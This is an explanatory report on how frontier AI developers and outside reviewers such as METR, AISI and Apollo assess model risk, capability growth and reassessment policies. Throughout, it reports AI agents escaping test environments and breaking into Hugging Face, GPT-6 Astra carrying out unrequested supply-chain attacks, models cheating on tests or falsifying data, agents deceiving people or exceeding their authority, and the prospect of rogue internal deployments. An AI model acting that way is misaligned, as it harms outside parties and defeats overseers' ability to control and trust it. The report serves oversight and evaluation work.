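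*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment again in September, despite the company's security upgrades. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems detected the September escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested that claim. If it is true, the delay was in responding to the escape, not in detecting it.

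### Do these rates apply to ordinary use?

These test conditions were very different from those in ordinary products. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. They told agents to attack something, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computation than its customers can use. Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

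OpenAI has some direct evidence for this argument. Its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them on ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack transcripts OpenAI tried it on. These experiments are preliminary, but they are a good reason not to multiply 58% or 21% by the number of agents customers use.

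Developers' evaluations are weaker evidence that a large group failure can't happen in ordinary use. OpenAI's hundredfold figure is about how often a model compromises a system, which may not show how far an attack spreads once it has begun. In the invented example with 2,000 agents, a hundredfold reduction would cut the average number that misbehave on their own from 20 to 0.2, so most groups would have no problem. But unless the safeguards also made agents less likely to follow one another, an outbreak that did take hold would still involve about 1,600 agents.

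OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But rare combinations are more likely to occur as use grows, and people also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, such as finding a file that no longer exists. OpenAI also acknowledges that its research systems often run without the safeguards it uses in its products. Evidence that those safeguards work is therefore much less reassuring about agents inside the company than about customers' agents.

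## How soon do risk assessments go out of date?

A risk assessment describes a model, its users and its safeguards on a certain date. Even if it was accurate then, it could be misleading six months later. How quickly this happens depends a lot on how fast models improve, and they have recently improved faster than several published trends.

### Growth that outran the trend lines

METR's estimates of the best models' 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In its January 2026 table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

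The same table lists a time horizon of 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. A developer who planned with the slower trend would have expected the best models to reach about 6.5 hours by February 2026. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month.

One model is weak evidence, though, and Opus 4.6's result of 7 hours on METR's private tasks is close to the old trend. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the 89-day estimate was probably a bit too short. Later estimates are closer to four months.

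Much the same happened with hacking, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

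AISI's time horizons are for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI had timed people on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single unusual model, though it could still depend on an unusual set of tasks.

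AISI also applied its 80% standard to METR's software results and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is a fluke of the tasks chosen, although the two sets of results cover some of the same models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably do some tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. These rougher figures imply a doubling time of less than eight months.

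At least one measure has not kept accelerating. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but its growth has since stayed close to 14 or 15 points a year. The score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

A steady rise on this index is compatible with a steady doubling time. Progress probably sped up during 2024 and then mostly kept its new pace, with hacking as a possible exception. The average for 2019–2025 mixes a slow period with a fast one.

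### An eightfold change in a year

If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so an assessment that a developer renews once a year has to cover that much growth.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
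| 7 months (METR, 2019–2025) | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 4 months (later readings) | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

A model's danger depends on which harmful tasks it can do, so it doesn't rise in proportion to the model's time horizon. If an attack takes an expert ten hours, a model with a two-hour time horizon would usually fail at it, and one with a 16-hour time horizon would succeed more often than not. The same eightfold increase might make little difference for an attack that takes an expert two minutes or 2,000 hours. A developer therefore needs to know which harmful tasks are just beyond its models' current abilities.

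The table also describes the best model available, which is a different model every few months. A released model doesn't become more capable by itself, but people learn to get more out of it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Assessments could also go out of date because developers improve models without renaming them. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It completed the harder attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

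### A slow experiment on fast-changing models

Some of the best evidence about an AI model's dangers comes from experiments with people, but a newer model can come out before an experiment is finished. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet.

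The primary endpoint was completing the main series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others did. Those percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

When it appeared, the trial was good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten people in both groups failed. It was much weaker evidence about whether the models helped at all, because there were only nine successes. By a standard calculation, the AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the other group's to nearly three times as high.

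Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered people's chances by a quarter, or it might have more than doubled them. If a project needed three such tasks in a row and the effects multiplied, the interval would run from 0.4 to 18. The trial therefore can't rule out that these models pose no danger, or that they pose a fair amount.

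The models were already more than six months old when the results came out, so the reassuring finding that they made little difference to novices is a poor guide to newer models. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, developers could have relied on that finding for years, because newer models would very probably help them too.

The trial can't overturn Anthropic's presumption that its strongest models have reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known weapons. Developers can get more current results by running automated biology questions on every new model, but then they have to guess what a score means for a novice in a laboratory.

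### What makes a developer assess again?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It also required new tests every three months to catch improvements from further training and better tools.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days late, and explained that the delay had allowed better elicitation. In October 2024, it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, because rushed testers can easily miss what a model can do. But it also let the evidence get twice as old, around the time that models began to improve faster.

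An advantage of the compute rule was that a company can estimate compute before running any tests. The rule works less well when models improve in other ways. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce each answer.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the form that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

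Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly". Its August 2026 risk report covers an internal system called Model 2, and how big an advance that system was depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on one capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that wanted to avoid extra work could pick the first measure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

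Anthropic's policy doesn't set a number of users or requests that would require a new risk assessment. It does require the next risk report to cover any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. One of the policy's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it by gaining that reliance and access, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

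OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one. Examples of such changes include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding major features. Growth in users isn't listed, but the list is only illustrative, and an internal committee decides unclear cases. The main text sets no regular interval for reassessing a released model.

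One of OpenAI's safeguard rules does depend on scale. Before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The framework gives no number for "large-scale", so staff have to judge when a growing group of agents counts as a large-scale deployment.

The framework also went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and still referred readers to the framework it had announced in April 2025. That version did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI had to work them out when it already had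 one.

OpenAI has since proposed more checkpoints. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These rules would catch problems earlier, but after the last checkpoint a model can gain a hundred million users without another review.

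In December OpenAI suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Limits based on perplexity therefore have much the same weakness as Anthropic's old compute rule.

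Google DeepMind made a change similar to Anthropic's. The 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for new tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment for the first public release of a new frontier model, and another for a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. It doesn't require a new assessment when use of the same version grows.

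The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring companies to update their risk reports when use of a model grows. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples of such reasons include a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

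A company could dispute whether ten times as many users doing the same things is a "material change" in use. But the code also requires the company to state in advance any foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail, and a large increase in use could be one of them. OpenAI covers its regulatory duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes model reporting, incident response and framework updates.

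| Document | Does a more capable model trigger reassessment? | Regular interval | Does growth in use trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before version 3 | Yes, partly measured by compute | 3 months, later 6 | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes, if significantly more capable | 3 to 6 months | Only for some internal agents |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | None in the main text | Not listed, though major new features are |
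| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Yes | None fixed | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 6 months for the most capable models | Possibly, if use changes materially |

Companies have sensible reasons for relying on capability. A model doesn't become able to design a pathogen because another million people use it to process invoices, and any threshold based on the number of users would be arbitrary. Companies also watch for misuse after release, so they can notice a problem without a new assessment. Anthropic's scheduled risk reports should also account for some growth in use, since each must cover anything material to the risk.

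These reasons are much weaker for failures that become more numerous with use. A developer could deal with those by writing a limit on use into the assessment. Suppose 3 million clean trials show with 95% confidence that a failure happens at most once in a million uses, and the developer has decided to tolerate up to 1,000 such failures. The assessment then covers the first billion uses. The developer would need a new one after 100 days at 10 million uses a day, or after ten days at 100 million. Monitoring might justify a higher limit, but only if it can detect the failure.

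### What Anthropic's reports covered

A developer can also decide in advance which future models an assessment will cover. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and for future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion.

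Such a clause saves a company from repeating the same argument after every small update. It is safe only while the argument's premises hold for newer models. One of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time. That success rate is still far from reliable, but the claim needed checking again after only a few months.

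When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a new sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It also wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic's broader risk report that month had a simpler limit. Its argument about automated research applied to Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", in the words of METR's review. It therefore didn't cover the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March, so Anthropic had a model outside that scope within about a month. With a limit like this, readers can at least tell when the argument no longer applies, provided they know that the newer model exists.

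An assessment's conclusion can also become better supported over time. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate but still accepted its conclusion about Opus 4.6, partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. This can happen only if a model stays in use long enough for people to learn about it.

Readers also can't easily compare one report with the next, because Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February and August reports. One of these revisions reworded CB-2.

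The August report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of 15 July. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between this coverage date and publication. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the information in the latest one could be about seven months old when the next one appears. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow 3.4-fold in that period.

Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Capability grows by about 19% in a month at the same doubling time, which is still a fairly small gap, but relevant incidents can come to light in that time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July, one day after the coverage date, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' breaches at the end of the month. Anthropic may include later information in a risk report,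 but its policy doesn't guarantee that this information will be complete.

A later coverage date might not have solved the problem, because Anthropic didn't discover its own breaches, which dated back to April, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Mowshowitz cited this episode against the report's argument that Anthropic's monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour. If OpenAI's agents had been caught a month later, Anthropic might have published the August report without knowing about its own breaches.

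## What have outside reviewers added?

Anthropic found its own breaches only after another company's trouble prompted it to look. Outside reviewers can prompt such checks deliberately, by asking questions that a developer's staff haven't asked or running tests they haven't run.

### Three kinds of outside work

Outside reviewers who run their own tests on a model may find that it is more capable than the developer reported, or that it misbehaves in a situation the developer never tried. They usually learn little about how the company itself uses the model or whether anyone acts on its monitoring alerts.

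Other reviewers read the developer's risk report, ask for the evidence behind it and check whether the conclusion follows. They can catch a false premise, a miscounted survey or a missing threat. But they work mostly with evidence the developer collected, so they probably won't find a behaviour that nobody at the company tested for.

An outside reviewer can also assess a whole company. The reviewer chooses the questions, requests models and records, and reaches its own conclusion instead of grading the company's. This kind of assessment can cover models that the public never sees and risks that the company hasn't written about. It needs more access than other kinds of outside review, and the company still decides which records to hand over.

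METR has done all three. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best public record of what checking a developer's argument can achieve.

### A wrong answer about training

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its pilot report on sabotage, an internal team's critique of that draft, and sample data from earlier safety tests. METR agreed in October that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low.

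METR was less convinced by some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but noted that recognising a test and keeping quiet about a bad motive may not be complex tasks. A model could learn to do both in training without ever writing anything incriminating, and its good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

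METR's most useful discovery came from a routine request that Anthropic confirm or deny each assumption the review would depend on. Some of these assumptions concerned whether training had put pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem.

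Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding this. Its staff seem to have believed the first answer until somebody asked them to check it. A reviewer with only the report would probably have missed the mistake, and some reviewers work that way. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report.

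METR could verify only part of what Anthropic told it in 2025. It planned private interviews to check the company's written answers, but had completed only one when it published. It also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR dropped at least 11 of the original 23, many because Anthropic had improved its report.

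### The survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report and an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

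Many of those tests used invented scenarios, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. METR expected the model to recognise many of them as artificial, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. In its own time-horizon tests, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

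METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members and reported that none believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But according to the model's system card, three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

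METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on these people. If Anthropic questioned only those who had said yes, anyone who had wrongly said no also got no similar chance to reconsider, so the survey's result could move only towards the answer that favoured Anthropic's case. The five may have had good reasons to change their minds, but readers of the risk report wouldn't have known that any answers had changed.

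Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The two significant ones were about Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as almost the only likely source of misaligned goals and hadn't specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections about test recognition, which Anthropic could settle only with new experiments. METR (2026) reached the same overall conclusion about the revised report.

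### What the February risk report overlooked

In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It had some non-public material, including information from the March review. Without later evidence, such as METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

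Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

METR's broader criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Suppose people still make every important decision, but AI tools let them do two years' work in one. The company would then have half as long to develop safeguards for each new level of capability, a risk that remains even if AI can't yet replace researchers.

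METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that allowed for the expected changes. The second review still includes the criticism about acceleration, so METR evidently didn't expect the revision to resolve it.

By November, METR had evidence that this acceleration was happening. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI assistance explained much of the increase. According to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR had said that Anthropic's February argument left out this case, in which research speeds up without being fully automated.

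### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR did more than review a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving.

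METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but any of them could have dropped out without METR disclosing it. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and reported that the others left out nothing important to those conclusions.

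METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

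For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It found that they could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, particularly where progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. When they faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. It also found that the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

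Part of this evidence came from incidents the companies had reported privately to METR. A reviewer of one risk report wouldn't see incidents at other companies, and a tester with a few days' access to one model might never provoke such incidents. The finding about hard tasks also seems to have been borne out two months later, when agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of those agents had been given tasks that were probably impossible.

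METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second edition by early December. Its November assessment of Anthropic goes deeper but covers only one company and a narrower question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data.

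The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that are easy to grade, or that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been faster than the records suggest. METR's researchers partly disagreed with one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so METR's work largely confirmed and strengthened the company's own claim.

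METR disagreed with Anthropic more clearly about what the acceleration meant for the company's rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than a dispute about a survey because crossing a threshold is supposed to change what a company does.

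### Astra, in OpenAI's tests and in others'

Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra gave a more mixed picture than OpenAI's launch announcement. AISI tested Astra before its release on simulated cybersecurity tasks, with the classifiers that normally block attacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which slips harmful code into software that other people will install. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the projects it attacked were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real project was at risk.

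Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* collects results from OpenAI and several outside testers. Most of the results favour Astra over Sol.

| Who ran the test | What they measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
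| Apollo Research | Falsifying data in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Gray Swan | Falling for a prompt injection within 15 attempts | 27% | 8.5% |

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Sol and Astra would exceed their authority. OpenAI found that Sol did so more often, while AISI found the opposite. Both results could easily be correct. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol's lower rate in AISI's test may partly reflect failed attempts. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than Sol, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Astra may also have learned to avoid the kind of overreach that OpenAI tested for without learning to avoid other kinds.

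OpenAI had reported the behaviour before AISI published these figures, but its evidence came from AISI. Astra's system card, published at its release on 3 September, includes earlier AISI tests in which the model pursued supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet. When the instructions prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). According to Gooding, OpenAI's launch announcement left out these results and gave the 0% figure from OpenAI's own test.

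AISI describes the higher figure of 29.2% as the result of a new evaluation, so it doesn't mean that the behaviour became more common during September. Clear instructions helped in that evaluation too, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI had listed exactly what was in scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

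AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. If it attacked only because it treated everything as simulated, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. But models have mistaken real systems for simulations, so this explanation isn't very reassuring. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. It is unclear whether AISI's findings influenced that decision.

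### Confirmation, correction and discovery

Outside reviewers have mostly supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra is exceptionally good at hacking. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges and Sol solved 34, although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In December, AISI reported stronger evidence from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no planted way in. Astra broke in on every run it completed, and Sol never did.

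AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The test falls well short of showing that these models can break into any well-defended company. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

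Leaving aside the October 2026 report, METR also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in each report discussed here. This is some evidence that Anthropic's conclusions were sound, but it is weaker than several independent measurements would be, because METR relied heavily on the information Anthropic chose to collect. Two people could also both accept a rating of "very low" even if their estimates of the risk differed a hundredfold.

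METR's questions led Anthropic to withdraw a factual answer about training, and METR also found the miscounted survey response. Neither correction changed METR's view of the overall risk. METR's three reviews in 2025 and early 2026 could not have prevented a release, because the models were already in public use. AISI tested Astra before its release and found a problem that OpenAI's own headline test had missed.

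The published cases are a biased sample, so counting them won't show how often developers are wrong. Suppose outsiders check 20 claims and find serious problems with five, a true rate of one in four. If they publish all five problems but only five of the 15 clean results, developers will appear to be wrong half the time. If companies instead keep three of the problems out of print and all 15 clean results appear, developers will appear to be wrong in two cases out of 17.

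The public record of outside reviews is probably biased in both directions. Testers look where they expect trouble, and a surprising attack attracts more attention than an uneventful test. On the other hand, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March review, and METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Developers may also fix mistakes that reviewers find in a draft, so the public never sees them. METR recommends that people read its reviews of Anthropic's original 2026 reports rather than the updated ones, which makes some of these fixes visible.

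### Has anyone estimated the risk at scale?

None of these outside evaluations appears to estimate how many serious failures to expect given how much people actually use the models. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments covers what agents could plausibly do, not how often they would try. AISI's 29.2% comes from difficult, artificial tasks and isn't a rate for ordinary use.

Apollo came closest to the sample sizes needed to detect rare failures. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. With only 100 runs, as it used for Sol, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data could cause, and Astra never falsified any. The 95% upper bound on the falsification rate for that version of the task is therefore about 1 in 6,700. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending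 on how much reasoning it did, and Apollo had only three days. Apollo said the low rates gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Anthropic had tried to test part of the problem directly by asking Opus 4.6 to misbehave so rarely that nobody would see it in testing, but often enough that it would happen at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't got the model's best performance and didn't trust the result. METR complained that the report didn't state the score, and when METR asked for it, Anthropic replied privately that it was low. A low score offers little reassurance, because the test didn't draw out the model's full ability.

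METR was more confident in its March conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious disasters, but much weaker evidence against failures that nobody notices. When METR wrote its review, Anthropic was automatically monitoring only about 10% of its Claude Code use. If Anthropic had monitored a random tenth of all sessions, and ten sessions had contained serious misbehaviour, it would have had a 35% chance of missing all ten. METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%.

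Even full monitoring catches only what somebody has taught the monitor to recognise. AISI used earlier incidents to design its Astra test, and thinks testers could do far more of this. But it called spotting failures that no earlier model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

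## What do outside reviewers need to be reliable?

AISI's open question of how to spot a failure that no earlier model has shown is partly technical. But even a skilled tester will probably miss such a failure if they have only three days, a public account and no information about how the company uses the model. Reviewers need access to the model and its records, enough time and people, and income that doesn't depend on the result. They also need to start before the final version exists and be free to publish. A reviewer who lacks any one of these can reach the wrong conclusion despite doing everything else well.

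### Seeing the model and how people use it

Evaluators with black-box access can send a model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each token. With white-box access, evaluators can study all of the model's inner workings and train it further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms to compare what outsiders can learn from each level of access.

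Testers who can use only the public product may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. Suppose a model can plan a cyber attack, but a classifier blocks the plan. The tester would record a failure, but an attacker who got around the classifier would receive the plan. Developers can prevent this mistake by giving testers a version without refusals or classifiers, which is still black-box access. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps, because it may show that the model found a solution and then held it back.

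Token probabilities matter most for rare answers, because evaluators with grey-box access can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer instead of sampling thousands of answers to see whether it appears.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators who can inspect a model's internals have some chance of noticing this, though they still have to work out what the internal signals mean.

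Outside reviewers need usage records even when they have complete access to a model, because access doesn't show them how people use it. A reviewer who correctly measures how often an agent deletes the wrong files in tests still needs those records to estimate how often this will happen to customers, and to find the kinds of request that the tests left out.

### Time, and an early start

Outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and AISI each got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

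Short tests tend to understate what a model can do. When an agent fails a task, testers have to find out whether the model lacks the ability or a tool in the harness is broken. Without time to fix the tool and repeat the run, they may report the low score. Extra time also reduces false alarms, since testers can check whether a worrying success was genuine.

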